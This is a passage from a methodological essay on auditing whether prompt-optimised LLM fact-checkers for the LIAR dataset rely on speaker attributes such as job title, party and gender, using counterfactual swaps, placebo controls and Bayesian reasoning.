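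The resulting prompt still tells the classifier to consider the "speaker's background (if provided)" and the speaker's possible motivations. Since neither model knew which statements were false, this advice must come from the writing model's assumptions about fact-checking, perhaps influenced by the details in the records. F1 rose from 65.4 with the starting prompt to 67.1, on a scale of 0 to 100. But the new prompt also introduced a structured fact-check and a five-point rating, so the rise can't be attributed to the advice about the speaker's background.

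The critics in ProTeGi and BO-LLM can draw on the same assumptions, so their mentioning the speaker is not evidence that they detected a pattern in the labelled errors. The labels could still have affected which prompts the search later kept.

Yan and colleagues ran five searches with the same classifier and 461 test statements, and printed one LIAR prompt from each. GPO is another search method, and C-MOP is their own method.

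| Search | F1 | Does the prompt use source attributes? | Main instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProTeGi | 60.17 | No | Answer Yes (a lie) only if the statement is unverifiable |
| GPO | 61.82 | Yes | Judge by job title, state, party and context |
| SPO | 62.03 | Yes | Check facts and wording, and assess source bias from job title, state and party |
| PromptWizard | 62.04 | Lists them, but gives them no role | Look for evidence in the context, otherwise use own knowledge |
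| C-MOP | 66.16 | No, forbids it | Apply detailed rules for different kinds of claim |

The two prompts that use source attributes score in the middle, and the best-scoring prompt tells the model to ignore the speaker. This is only weak evidence against the attributes, because the prompts differ in nearly everything else. The first four scores are also too close to rank. GPO's F1 had a standard deviation of 3.5 points over three runs, and each printed prompt scored above its method's average.

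ProTeGi's prompt is a good example of how little we can learn from a prompt's text alone. It instructs the model to answer "No" to every statement framed as a fact, "without verifying truthfulness". A model that followed this instruction would miss every lie about a checkable fact. Yet an F1 of 60 for lies requires many "Yes" verdicts. If 44% of the statements are lies and 60% of the "Yes" verdicts are right, the model would have answered "Yes" to 44% of all statements. Unless the reported F1 averages over both classes, the model either treated a large share of political claims as unverifiable or didn't follow the prompt.

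PromptWizard's prompt also includes an odd worked example. It is about a claim on how many starting quarterbacks the Chicago Bears have had, and the model answer gives the number of games started (161) instead of the number of players. The prompt scores no worse than similar prompts.

Yan and colleagues also print earlier stages of C-MOP's search.

| Step | F1 | Treatment of the speaker |
|---|---|---|
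| 0 | 40.92 | None, and the prompt doesn't state the task |
| 2 | 53.44 | Judge by the statement, job title, state and party |
| 4 | 58.67 | Disregard party and the speaker's role |
| 10 | 64.21 | Ignore party, role, title and position |
| 20 | 66.16 | Ignore the speaker's identity |

Neither of the two gains in F1 isolates the effect of the source attributes. F1 rose 12.5 points between step 0 and step 2, when the attributes were added. But the step 0 prompt says only that the model is an expert at accomplishing tasks, and the step 2 prompt is the first in the table to explain that "Yes" means a false statement, which alone could account for the gain. Later prompts told the model to ignore the speaker, and F1 rose another 12.7 points, but the search was also adding rules about statistics, rankings and compound claims. These rules may have helped enough to hide a loss from dropping the attributes.

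Methods that combine prompts make it even harder to attribute a gain to particular words. *ELPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 72.1 on LIAR from a weighted vote among several prompts, so no single prompt accounts for the gain. As described, the procedure also fits the vote weights on the test set.

### Crossing the clause with the attributes

The auditor can test the effect of the source clause, the words that direct the model to the speaker, by removing it from a copy of the final prompt. Everything else stays the same, including the definition of "Yes" and the answer format. The auditor then runs both versions on the same statements and compares their accuracy.

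That test measures the total effect of the clause but doesn't explain it. The clause might help because the model makes better use of job title and party, or because the extra words change how it judges statements in general. To separate these, the auditor also varies the attributes in the records, in three ways:

- Real attributes: each statement keeps its own speaker's job title, state and party.
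- Removed attributes: the three fields say "not given".
- Shuffled attributes: each statement receives the job title, state and party of another statement's speaker.

Shuffling keeps the same number of senators and Republicans in the data, but the speakers' attributes no longer carry information about the statements next to them. The three fields should move together to avoid creating combinations that never occur, such as a governor of one state with the party of another state's mayor. The auditor should also make sure that no statement gets its own speaker's attributes back, and repeat the shuffle several times, because the result of a single shuffle could be due to chance.

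Let $A_{1,\text{real}}$ be the accuracy with the clause and real attributes, $A_{0,\text{real}}$ the accuracy without the clause, and so on for the shuffled records. The interaction is the clause's effect with real attributes minus its effect with shuffled ones:

$$I=(A_{1,\text{real}}-A_{0,\text{real}})-(A_{1,\text{shuffled}}-A_{0,\text{shuffled}})$$

If the clause helps by making the model use correct information about the speaker, it should help only when that information is correct, and $I$ should be about as large as the clause's whole effect. If only its wording matters, the clause should help just as much with shuffled attributes, and $I$ should be near zero.

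Here is an example with invented accuracies. Its last row is for a control clause, an instruction of the same length that has nothing to do with the speaker.

| Invented accuracies | Real | Removed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 54% | 53% | 52% |
| Source clause | 60% | 54% | 53% |
| Control clause | 55% | 54% | 53% |

The source clause adds 6 points with real attributes and 1 point with shuffled ones, so the interaction is 5 points. The control clause adds 1 point in every column, so its interaction is zero. In this example, 5 of the 6 points depend on the attributes belonging to the right statement, and the remaining point is no more than any added sentence would bring.

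Shuffling can create mismatches between a statement and the speaker's record. For example, a statement containing "when I was governor" may be paired with the record of a state representative from elsewhere, and the model may treat the mismatch as a sign of a lie. Subtracting the shuffled accuracy without the clause removes this effect as long as it is equally strong with and without the clause. But a clause about the speaker could make the model more sensitive to mismatches, which would inflate the interaction. The auditor can check for this by repeating the analysis without statements that mention the speaker's own office, state or party. The column with removed attributes also helps because it contains no mismatches, although its source clause refers to missing information.

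Detecting an interaction takes more data than a simple comparison because an interaction combines two differences, each with its own noise. If the clause changes correctness on 20% of statements in both columns, and the changes are independent, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction requires about 1,250 statements. This is twice as many as a plain gain of that size would require, and LIAR's test split is just large enough. The nine cells in the example would need about 11,500 short requests to the model, plus repeats.

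### Choosing fair control clauses

A control clause should be in the same position as the source clause and have the same grammar and length. For example, the control for "consider the speaker's job title, state and party" might be "consider the statement's spelling, punctuation and length". It shouldn't mention facts, evidence or plausibility, because considering those could improve the model's answers.

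The auditor needs several controls, because irrelevant text can change a score so much. Ten, for example, would show how much accuracy varies between arbitrary additions and whether the source clause stands out. The comparison would still favour the source clause, because a search selected it, whereas the auditor just wrote the controls. Testing on fresh statements removes any advantage from scoring well by chance on the selection set, but the selected words may also suit this particular model for reasons unrelated to their meaning, as Batorski and colleagues' gibberish sometimes did. It is fairer to compare the source clause with the control that scores best on the selection set, chosen from about as many candidates as the original search considered.

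The auditor should also paraphrase the source clause. For example, "Take into account who is speaking and what office they hold" means nearly the same as a request to consider the job title. If the gain disappears when the clause is reworded, the model was probably responding to the original wording.

Zexuan Zhong, Dan Friedman and Danqi Chen used a control of this kind in 2021. They studied prompts that a program had tuned to draw facts, such as people's birthplaces, out of a language model. To test whether a high score showed that the model had stored the facts, they ran the same kind of search on an untrained model, which had random weights and had stored no facts. It still got some answers right, because the prompts exploited regularities in the examples used to tune them, such as some answers being much more common than others.

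An untrained model can't follow an English instruction, so running BO-LLM's prompts on one would produce only noise. The closest equivalent to that test is to blank out the statement and leave the attributes. If the classifier still does better than always giving the same answer, it can't be doing so by checking the claim.

### Reading the pattern

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The source clause helps only with real attributes, and the controls do little | The clause makes the model use the attributes, which predict the labels in this dataset |
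| The source clause helps equally with real, removed and shuffled attributes, and more than the controls do | The wording changes how the model judges all statements |
| The control clauses help as much as the source clause | The content of the source clause doesn't matter |
| Real attributes beat shuffled ones by the same margin with and without the clause | The model was already using the attributes, and the clause doesn't increase their contribution |
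| The source clause changes nothing with real attributes but lowers accuracy with shuffled ones | The model relies more on the attributes and gains nothing from it |

The last row is a reason to report every cell and not just the interaction. If the clause's effect is zero with real attributes and −5 points with shuffled ones, the interaction is 5 points, the same as in the invented example, even though the clause produced no gain.

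For BO-LLM, one should take the fourth row seriously, since the starting prompt already allowed the model to use all three attributes.

It also helps to record the share of "lie" verdicts in each cell. If a clause about credibility raises that share by the same amount whether the attributes are real, removed or shuffled, it has made the model more likely to answer "lie" in general, much as the false rule in Web of Lies made it less likely to answer "unknown".

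BO-LLM's final prompt needs a larger version of the experiment to separate the effects of three changes: mentioning factual accuracy, mentioning credibility and bias, and replacing "lie" with "false". Removing one change at a time can mislead if two of them have the same effect, because the remaining one will compensate for the one removed. Testing all eight combinations would avoid this and show whether the credibility clause adds anything once the prompt tells the model to consider factual accuracy.

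## Measuring how much verdicts depend on who is speaking

An auditor can use a counterfactual swap to measure how much verdicts depend on the speaker, which accuracy doesn't show. The auditor runs the same statement again with only one source attribute changed and checks whether the verdict changes. This requires no correct labels, unlike the shuffling that helps to explain a gain in accuracy.

### Flips and gaps

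Let $f_i(a)$ be 1 if the classifier calls statement $i$ false when the attribute has the value $a$, and 0 if it calls the statement true. For two values $a$ and $b$ and $N$ statements, the flip rate is the share of statements whose verdict changes:

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|f_i(a)-f_i(b)\right|$$

The directional gap is the average difference with its sign kept:

$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f_i(a)-f_i(b)\bigr)$$

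A positive gap means more "false" verdicts for speakers with value $a$. $f_i$ can also be the model's probability of answering "false", which captures shifts too small to change a verdict.

Many flips can coexist with a gap of zero. Suppose an auditor takes 100 statements typical of Republicans and 100 typical of Democrats, runs each one under both party labels, and gets these invented results:

| Statements | "False" only as a Republican | "False" only as a Democrat | Same verdict |
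|---|---|---|---|
| 100 typical of Republicans | 2 | 18 | 80 |
| 100 typical of Democrats | 18 | 2 | 80 |
| All 200 | 20 | 20 | 160 |

The flip rate is 20%, but the gap is zero because the flips cancel out. This classifier tends to answer "false" when a statement doesn't fit the speaker's party, whichever party that is. The gap is 16 points within each half of the data, but in opposite directions. An auditor who reported only the overall gap would miss that 40 of the 200 verdicts depended on the speaker's party.

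### Flips without a swap

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so some verdicts change even when the input doesn't. Suppose the model calls a statement false with probability $p$ for one speaker and $q$ for another. Two runs with the first speaker disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs with the second disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. One run with each disagrees with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates from the swap rate leaves

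$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\bigl[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\bigr]=(p-q)^2$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.6, swapping the speaker changes the verdict 50% of the time. Identical reruns would differ 49% of the time on average, so the swap adds only 1 point, even though the directional gap is 10 points. The raw flip rate can therefore greatly overstate the speaker's effect, and the excess over reruns can make a sizeable gap look trivial. An auditor needs the flip rate, the rerun rate and the gap.

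### Invented posters on PolitiFact claims

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026), the most careful experiment of this kind, tests whether a model is more likely to call a claim false when the poster is, say, a line cook instead of an accountant. The researchers took PolitiFact claims from an extended version of LIAR and presented each as a social-media post from an invented user, such as a 74-year-old accountant in Minneapolis who graduated from Ohio State. They randomised the poster's age, gender, origin, education, job, followers and record of earlier posts, and, for politically neutral claims, the poster's party.

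They calculated each answer from the model's probabilities for its next word, as $P(\text{False})/(P(\text{True})+P(\text{False}))$, so random word choice did not affect the result. They converted this value to the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 1. Near a probability of one half, a difference of 0.01 on that scale is about 0.4 percentage points. Their job gap is the value for service and manual workers minus the value for accountants, executives and physicians.

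AlDahoul and Zaki compared models before and after post-training, the stage at which a developer teaches a program that continues text to follow instructions and answer questions. They tested six model families on 1,792 claims, with about 30,000 prompts for each version of a model. Post-training raised the job gap by 0.021 in Tülu-3 70B and by 0.023 in OLMo-2 32B, a little under one percentage point each. Both models used Tülu-3, a published post-training recipe that other developers can reuse. In the other four families the gap changed by between −0.002 and +0.012, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from changes in how the model reacted to irrelevant details. Llama-3.1 70B is the most informative comparison because Tülu-3 70B starts from the same base model, and Meta's own post-training of that model changed the gap by −0.002.

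The effect in OLMo-2 32B appeared in three separate runs, but it shrank from 0.043 to 0.033 and then 0.023. The first run covered three sizes of OLMo-2, and only this size showed an effect, so the winner's curse may have inflated the first estimate. The effect also depended on the profile's format. When the account appeared as a card with labelled fields instead of a line of biography, the change was 0.032 in Tülu-3 70B but only 0.001 in OLMo-2 32B.

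AlDahoul and Zaki could also read the poster's job from OLMo-2 32B's internal activity almost perfectly both before and after post-training. Post-training therefore hadn't made the model better at registering the job, but it had changed how the job affected the verdict. Strengthening the internal signal for a lower-status job pushed the original model towards "true" and the post-trained model towards "false". The researchers found this pattern on 400 claims, fixed their predictions, and confirmed it on 400 new ones. A prompt that names the speaker's job might similarly change how the model uses job information it already has, but this experiment changed the training, not the prompt.

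Only about 2% of pairs with a lower-status and a higher-status poster received different verdicts, both before and after post-training. Before post-training, these differences favoured lower-status posters by 0.9 points. Afterwards they were nearly balanced, favouring lower-status posters by 0.1 points, even though the probabilities now slightly favoured higher-status posters.

On October 10, 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki tested seven commercial models on 800 claims: three Claude models from Anthropic, three GPT models from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. None was more doubtful of claims from lower-status posters. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly more lenient towards them, rating their claims 0.62 points lower on a scale from 0 (certainly true) to 100 (certainly false). This was the only gap that remained statistically significant after correction for testing seven models.

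The researchers happened to submit the same Claude verdict requests twice, and 3–4% of verdicts differed between the two runs. That is more than the 2% that changed with the poster's job in the open model. The average gaps were the same in both Claude runs.

### Placebos, a positive control and false findings

A gap of under one point is only believable if the model doesn't react as strongly to things that are obviously irrelevant. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore gave their posters placebo attributes, which are details that cannot bear on the truth of a claim: a favourite colour, a star sign, a favourite season and a pet. They divided the values of each into two pairs in every possible way, which gave twelve comparisons built like the job comparison. For each one they calculated how much post-training had changed the gap, $\Delta_{\text{split}}$, and its standard error. They estimated the background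 drift as

$$\sigma^2_{\text{drift}}=\max\!\left(0,\ \overline{\Delta^2_{\text{split}}}-\overline{\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{split}}}\right)$$

The bars denote averages over the twelve comparisons. The first term is how much the reactions to placebos changed, and the second is how much they would appear to change through sampling error alone. A change $\Delta$ in the job gap counted only if

$$\Delta-1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\sigma^2_{\text{drift}}}>0$$

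This rule was necessary because, in an earlier stage of the project, training had shifted a model's response to a favourite-colour emoji by up to 0.029, as much as the job effect.

A finding of no effect also needs checking, because a model that ignores the whole profile will show no job gap either. The researchers used a positive control, a change that ought to affect the verdict. They gave some posters two earlier posts rated false, and a model passed only if it was less likely to judge those posters' claims true. The model also had to put at least half of its probability on the words "True" and "False", and to separate true claims from false ones reasonably well when no account was shown.

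AlDahoul and Zaki tried eleven open models during the project, and five failed at least one check. Two did not distinguish true from false well enough. Two others, including Gemma 3 27B from the six-family test, failed the positive control. The fifth put 3% or less of its probability on the two answer words after training. Such models had still produced plausible-looking effects.

All the commercial models passed the positive control on their main measure, which for most was the 0–100 rating. But the one-word verdicts from Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed even in response to a record of false posts. The lack of a job gap in those verdicts is therefore not very informative, and the ratings are better evidence.

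Another false finding came from a scaling correction. Post-training makes models better at separating true claims from false ones, which can magnify every difference between their answers. To allow for this, the researchers at first multiplied the original model's gap by about 2.5 before subtracting it from the final model's gap. A 7-billion-parameter model then appeared to have developed a job effect of 0.069. The unscaled change was only 0.011, and on new claims it was −0.007. These figures imply gaps of roughly −0.039 before post-training and −0.028 after, so the model was lenient towards lower-status posters throughout, and the scaling made it look suspicious of them. AlDahoul and Zaki now recommend reporting the raw change first.

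### Job titles in three forms

In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) asked six models whether 8,243 statements from the LIAR dataset were true. They gave each speaker's job title in a neutral, a male and a female form, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". For example, GPT-4.1 Mini rated a claim about the cost of illegal immigration true when the speaker was an "Assemblyman", but false when the speaker was an "Assembly Member" or "Assemblywoman".

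The share of statements whose verdicts differed among the three forms ranged from 9.79% for Qwen-3 14B to 35.13% for Llama-3.2 3B. Directional gaps were much smaller. The largest was 3.3 points, in Gemma-3 12B, which gave more "false" verdicts to statements with male titles than to those with neutral ones. Between male and female titles, the gap reached 2.3 points against men in two models and 0.8 points against women in another. GPT-4.1 Mini had no statistically significant gap.

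Chalehchaleh and colleagues ran every prompt five times with different random seeds, but they used the repeats only for averages, standard deviations and significance tests. They don't report how often runs that differ only in their seed disagree, so readers can't tell from the published figures how many flips gender caused. In Llama-3.2 3B the three pairwise flip rates are almost equal, between 23.1% and 23.6%, which is what noise alone would produce. The missing baseline could be computed from the existing repeats by comparing neutral titles in one run with the same neutral titles in another.

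Noise alone doesn't explain the results for GPT-4.1 Mini. On 7.42% of statements, the male and female titles led to the same verdict and the neutral title led to a different one. The male title was the exception on 3.01% of statements and the female title on 3.47%. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that explicit gender words trigger the model's safety training and make it more consistent. A simpler explanation is that "male judge" and "female judge" both contain an extra word that "judge" lacks. Testing a placebo such as "left-handed judge" could help decide between these explanations.

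These flip rates are far above the 2% in OLMo-2 32B for several reasons besides the different attribute:

- The figures of 9.79% and 35.13% count any disagreement among three versions. With only two possible verdicts, a disagreement always affects exactly two of the three pairs, so these figures are 1.5 times the average pairwise flip rate.
- Chalehchaleh and colleagues used the models' default settings, which normally include random word choice. AlDahoul and Zaki read the probabilities directly.
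- AlDahoul and Zaki dropped the two middle ratings, "half true" and "barely true". Chalehchaleh and colleagues apparently kept them, and a verdict on a half-true claim is easier to tip.
- The open models in *Unequal Verdicts* were smaller, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and ran in a compressed form. The open models in the six-family test had 24 to 70 billion.
- A job title was the only information about the speaker in *Unequal Verdicts*, whereas the poster's job was one detail among many.

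No experiment has separated these reasons, so their relative importance is unknown. The two studies' directional gaps are much closer. One found gaps of up to 2.3 points between male and female titles, and the other found gaps of up to 1.1 points between higher-status and lower-status jobs in the commercial models' verdicts.

### Party labels and other sources

BO-LLM's prompts name party more pointedly than any other attribute. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, gave models 3,547 LIAR statements by Republicans and Democrats, with and without the real speaker and party. The table shows the models' accuracy.

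| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement alone | 64.5% | 67.7% | 62.2% |
| With speaker | 62.3% | 70.6% | 63.2% |
| With party | 59.7% | 69.6% | 62.2% |
| With both | 60.8% | 70.0% | 61.6% |

Adding the speaker's party lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 4.8 points, so it must have changed at least 4.8% of the verdicts. Gemini's overall accuracy didn't change, but any number of its verdicts could have flipped in ways that cancelled out. Jeoung and colleagues added the speakers' real parties and never swapped them, so we can't calculate a flip rate or a directional gap from their table.

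The paper also reports that a fourth model, Llama2-70b, improved from 48.2% to 73.9% on Democrats' statements when it was given the party. But with party labels, the model answered only 1.59% of the prompts about Democrats, or about 23 statements. An auditor should count refusals before interpreting any difference, since a label can change which statements a model answers.

AlDahoul and Zaki swapped the poster's party label on 552 politically neutral claims. Post-training shifted the verdicts of Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B towards doubting posters labelled "Proud Republican" more than those labelled "Proud Democrat", and shifted OLMo-2 32B the other way. Unlike the job effect, the direction depended on the base model, not the training recipe. So even for one attribute, an auditor cannot rely on a general result and needs to test the model in question.

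Two other experiments test judgements other than truth and show how much a label can matter. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave four models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, showing each statement without a party label and with each of four party labels. The models classified each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and naming the far-right FPÖ made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. The researchers ran everything ten times with randomness in word choice set to the minimum. The two Llama models were almost perfectly consistent across runs, while the two OpenAI models still varied somewhat.

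A party label can be useful in this task, because a vague sentence about "the situation with the immigrants" means different things coming from different parties. But the labels still influenced the models when the prompt told them to ignore the party. The best-scoring LIAR prompt from the C-MOP search ends by telling the model to ignore the speaker's identity. The model may not comply, so that prompt needs the same swaps as one that asks for the party.

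Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short texts under ten descriptions of the source, producing 192,000 ratings. With no source given, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the texts to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The largest drop was in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, where agreement fell by 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international relations.

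A press release on this work, distributed by the science news service idw, recommends running a question with and without the source and treating a changed answer as a sign of likely bias. This is a reasonable first check, but one changed answer is weak evidence because a model can give different verdicts even when the requests are identical.

### Speakers who don't fit their statements

The large drops in Germani and Spitale's experiment seem to come partly from improbable pairings of view and source. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a text supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the text was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning included the expectation that a Chinese person would support the One-China principle. Similarly, the American model Grok 2's agreement with a text in favour of universal public healthcare fell from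 95% to 0% when the source changed from "a person" to "a person from the USA", because the text didn't match the American system. Germani and Spitale argue that the models were judging whether the view fitted the source, not expressing hostility to a nationality.

Swapping speaker details in political statements can easily produce a speaker who never existed. Changing the Texas senator's party to "Democrat", for instance, would describe nobody in office at the time. One example in *Unequal Verdicts* has a "Former Female President", although the United States has never had one. If the model answers "false" because the record looks wrong, the flip is weak evidence of how it treats women or Democrats in real use.

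As with shuffling, the auditor can use only combinations of job, state and party that occur in the data. AlDahoul and Zaki sampled job and education together for the same reason. It also helps to sort statements by whether they fit the new speaker and report a separate gap for each group, as in the example with 200 statements.

When Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated their experiment on 200 statements about mostly less divisive topics, they found no systematic differences between the parties. A test that leaves out every awkward pairing and uses only neutral claims may therefore miss party effects that appear on the topics fact-checkers deal with most.

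Some statements also reveal who is speaking, so a swapped record can contradict them, just as a shuffled one can. Chalehchaleh and colleagues removed statements and job titles that revealed the speaker's gender, and AlDahoul and Zaki left out first-person claims altogether. A famous quotation is harder to catch because the model may recognise the speaker without such clues. The swapped record then conflicts with the model's memory, and a verdict that doesn't flip may only mean that the model relied on that memory. The auditor can show the model the statement alone, ask it to name the speaker, and analyse the recognised statements separately.

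### Swapping under both prompts

All of these experiments used prompts that the researchers had written or fixed in advance. They show that verdicts can depend on a speaker's job, gender or party, but not whether prompt optimisation makes this worse. To find out, the auditor has to run the same swaps on the same statements under the original prompt and the optimised one, and compare the changes. For a directional gap, the quantity of interest is

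$$\Delta G=G_{\text{optimised}}-G_{\text{original}}$$

Here is an invented result for a party swap, with a star-sign line added to the record as a placebo:

| | Original prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, identical rerun | 5% | 5% |
| Flip rate, star sign | 6% | 6% |
| Flip rate, party | 9% | 16% |
| Gap, star sign | 0 points | −1 point |
| Gap, party (Republican minus Democrat) | +1 point | +6 points |

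The optimised prompt raises the flip rate for party by 7 points, and 6 of those points come from extra "false" verdicts for Republicans. Neither reruns nor star signs account for this. If the flip rate for party had been 9% under both prompts, the optimised prompt would have mentioned party without making verdicts depend on it more.

A real audit needs several placebos. AlDahoul and Zaki's drift formula also works here, with the change of prompt replacing post-training, because new wording can also shift how irrelevant details affect a model's output. For a positive control, the auditor can add a line to some records stating that the speaker's last two claims were rated false. This is especially useful for BO-LLM's later prompts, where the model is asked about credibility. If even an explicit bad record doesn't change the verdicts, the model probably isn't following the prompt.

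The auditor should convert every "Yes" or "No" into "true" or "false" before calculating anything. ProTeGi's rewritten prompt reversed the meaning of "Yes", so without the conversion a gap against Republicans would look like a gap against Democrats. The auditor should also check that both prompts separate true statements from false ones at all. BO-LLM's starting prompt had an accuracy of 0.470, so it might well fail AlDahoul and Zaki's test of this, which would make a comparison with it hard to interpret.

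To check whether the words about the speaker caused an increase, the auditor deletes only those words from the optimised prompt and runs the swaps again. For BO-LLM, it would also help to test the prompts from all four rounds in the table, because a request to weigh "credibility and bias" could make verdicts depend on party even when the prompt doesn't mention party.

Detecting small effects requires a lot of data. When flips in the two directions are about equally common, the standard error of a gap in verdicts is roughly $\sqrt{F/N}$, where $F$ is the flip rate and $N$ is the number of statements. With a flip rate of 10% and the 1,283 statements in LIAR's test split, the standard error is 0.9 points for one prompt and about 1.25 points for the difference between two, if their errors are independent. The auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 3.5 points. Detecting a change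 of 0.8 points, like the one in Tülu-3 70B, would take about 24,500 statements, nearly twice as many as LIAR contains. For effects of that size, the auditor should use the model's probabilities instead of its verdicts, if the developer makes them available.

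## Deciding whether the attribute is evidence or an accident of the data

If swapping the speaker's party changes a verdict, the classifier depends on party. This isn't necessarily a fault, since people also give less weight to claims from someone who is often wrong. An auditor needs to know why job title or party is correlated with false labels in LIAR. Politicians in some jobs may really make more false statements, PolitiFact may select their statements for checking differently, or the data may reveal the label.

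### When a speaker's record should change belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new information should change a belief. Let $F$ mean that a statement is false, $T$ that it is true, and $A$ that its speaker has a certain attribute, such as a poor record of accuracy. In odds form, the rule is

$$\frac{P(F\mid A)}{P(T\mid A)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(T)}\times\frac{P(A\mid F)}{P(A\mid T)}$$

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, compares how common the attribute is among false statements and among true ones. If the ratio is 1, the attribute is not evidence either way. Suppose 30% of claims are false, so the odds that a claim is false are 3 to 7, and speakers with poor records account for twice as large a share of the false claims as of the true ones. The ratio is then 2, and the odds that a claim from such a speaker is false are 6 to 7, a 46% chance.

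Short records should carry less weight, and a simple way to do this is to add ten imaginary statements to every record, three of them false to match the average. A speaker with one statement, rated false, then has an estimated rate of 4 in 11, or 36%. A speaker with 36 false statements out of 60 has an estimated rate of 39 in 70, or 56%.

The speaker matters most when the statement is hard to judge alone, which is common in PolitiFact's data. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, three people sorted 1,957 newer PolitiFact statements by whether anyone could judge them without more context, and classed 449 as impossible to judge. LIAR has such statements too, like "I said no to these big bank bailouts". The meaning of that claim depends on who said it, so job title and state help to interpret it only if they narrow down who "I" is.

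Once someone has checked the claim itself, the speaker should count for less. With $C$ for the result of the check, the odds become

$$\frac{P(F\mid C,A)}{P(T\mid C,A)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(T)}\times\frac{P(C\mid F)}{P(C\mid T)}\times\frac{P(A\mid F,C)}{P(A\mid T,C)}$$

Suppose the check finds figures that contradict the claim, and that it finds such figures 50 times as often for false claims as for true ones. The chance that the claim is false is then 95.5% without the speaker's record and 97.7% with it. The record now raises the chance by about 2 points, compared with 16 before the check.

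The last factor may also shrink towards 1. If a speaker's record is poor because they often make sweeping claims, and the classifier has already marked this claim down for being sweeping, counting the full record would penalise the same fault twice. Once Contorno had compared the Texas senator's claim about small businesses with Census figures, knowing the senator's party added almost nothing to the evidence on whether the claim was true.

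### Three meanings of "spurious"

Researchers call a correlation spurious for different reasons, and these lead to different conclusions about job title.

Under a causal definition, an attribute is spurious if changing it would not change whether the statement is true. Job title is then spurious unless the statement is about the speaker, because the number of business closures, for instance, doesn't depend on who mentions it. But a person's job may affect which statements they make. Governors, for example, may have staff who check their figures. Job title would then affect how often a person says something false, even though it doesn't affect whether a given statement is true.

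Under another definition, the one behind the term "spurious cue", a cue is spurious if $P(F\mid A)$ differs between the dataset and real use. This definition matters most for an audit, and it makes the answer depend on what the classifier is for. A correlation created by PolitiFact's choice of statements would be safe to use in a tool that predicts PolitiFact's ratings of statements it has already picked, but not in one that screens everything said in a debate.

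Under a third definition, an attribute is spurious if it doesn't improve the prediction once the content is known, or $P(F\mid C,A)=P(F\mid C)$. Whether an attribute is spurious in this sense depends on what information the classifier has. The word "senator" might improve the prediction of a model without the Census figures, but it adds nothing if the model has them.

The table applies these definitions to three invented situations involving governors.

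| Situation | Causal, with the statement fixed | Stability | Added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors are more accurate everywhere, and the classifier can't check the claim | spurious | genuine | genuine |
| Governors are more accurate everywhere, and the classifier can check the claim fully | spurious | genuine | spurious |
| Governors are no more accurate, but PolitiFact picks their statements differently, and the classifier can't check the claim | spurious | spurious outside PolitiFact's selection | genuine within LIAR |

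An attribute that raises accuracy on LIAR's test split adds information there, but it can still be useless elsewhere, as the last row shows.

### Statements PolitiFact chose to check

Wang collected LIAR's statements, which date mainly from 2007 to 2016, through PolitiFact's public data interface. Wang reread the reports behind a random sample of 200 and mostly agreed with the ratings (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This is good evidence that the ratings are reliable, but it doesn't show that the statements are typical of what politicians say.

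Some labels in LIAR measure consistency rather than truth. PolitiFact also has a Flip-O-Meter, which rates whether an official has changed position on an issue, and Wang merged its ratings into the others, so that "full flop" became "false" and "no flip" became "true". LIAR contains entries like "On banning earmarks", which make no claim, probably because PolitiFact gives its Flip-O-Meter items headings of this kind. Since PolitiFact rates elected officials this way and not, say, bloggers, job title can correlate with a "false" label that only means a change of mind. Such entries are probably a small part of the data.

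The larger issue is how PolitiFact picks statements, a process its founder, Bill Adair, described during the years LIAR covers. In *Principles of PolitiFact*, Adair (2013) wrote that the staff can't check everything, so they ask whether a statement is verifiable, significant and likely to spread, whether it may leave a misleading impression, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. In a 2009 television interview, he said more bluntly that the site will check a claim if "we think that an elected official or talk show host is wrong".

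Lucas Graves, a journalism scholar who watched fact-checkers at work, wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that they skip self-evidently true statements and favour ones that seem important or outlandish. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) points out that fact-checkers also don't publish every investigation, which tilts what they publish towards false claims. Staff at the American site FactCheck.org often drop a claim once it turns out to be true, according to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*.

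The mix of ratings also changes too much over time for politicians' honesty to be the main cause. In LIAR, 44% of statements have one of the three lowest ratings, compared with 85% of the 1,957 newer statements, which are mostly from October 2021 to November 2022.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied posts on X that users had asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to verify. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of those true. They also cite a count in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles had one of the top two ratings. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Grok is a different judge and the 51.4% leaves out its many mixed verdicts. Still, if about half of the posts that people doubted were true, PolitiFact's selection is probably far from a random sample of political claims.

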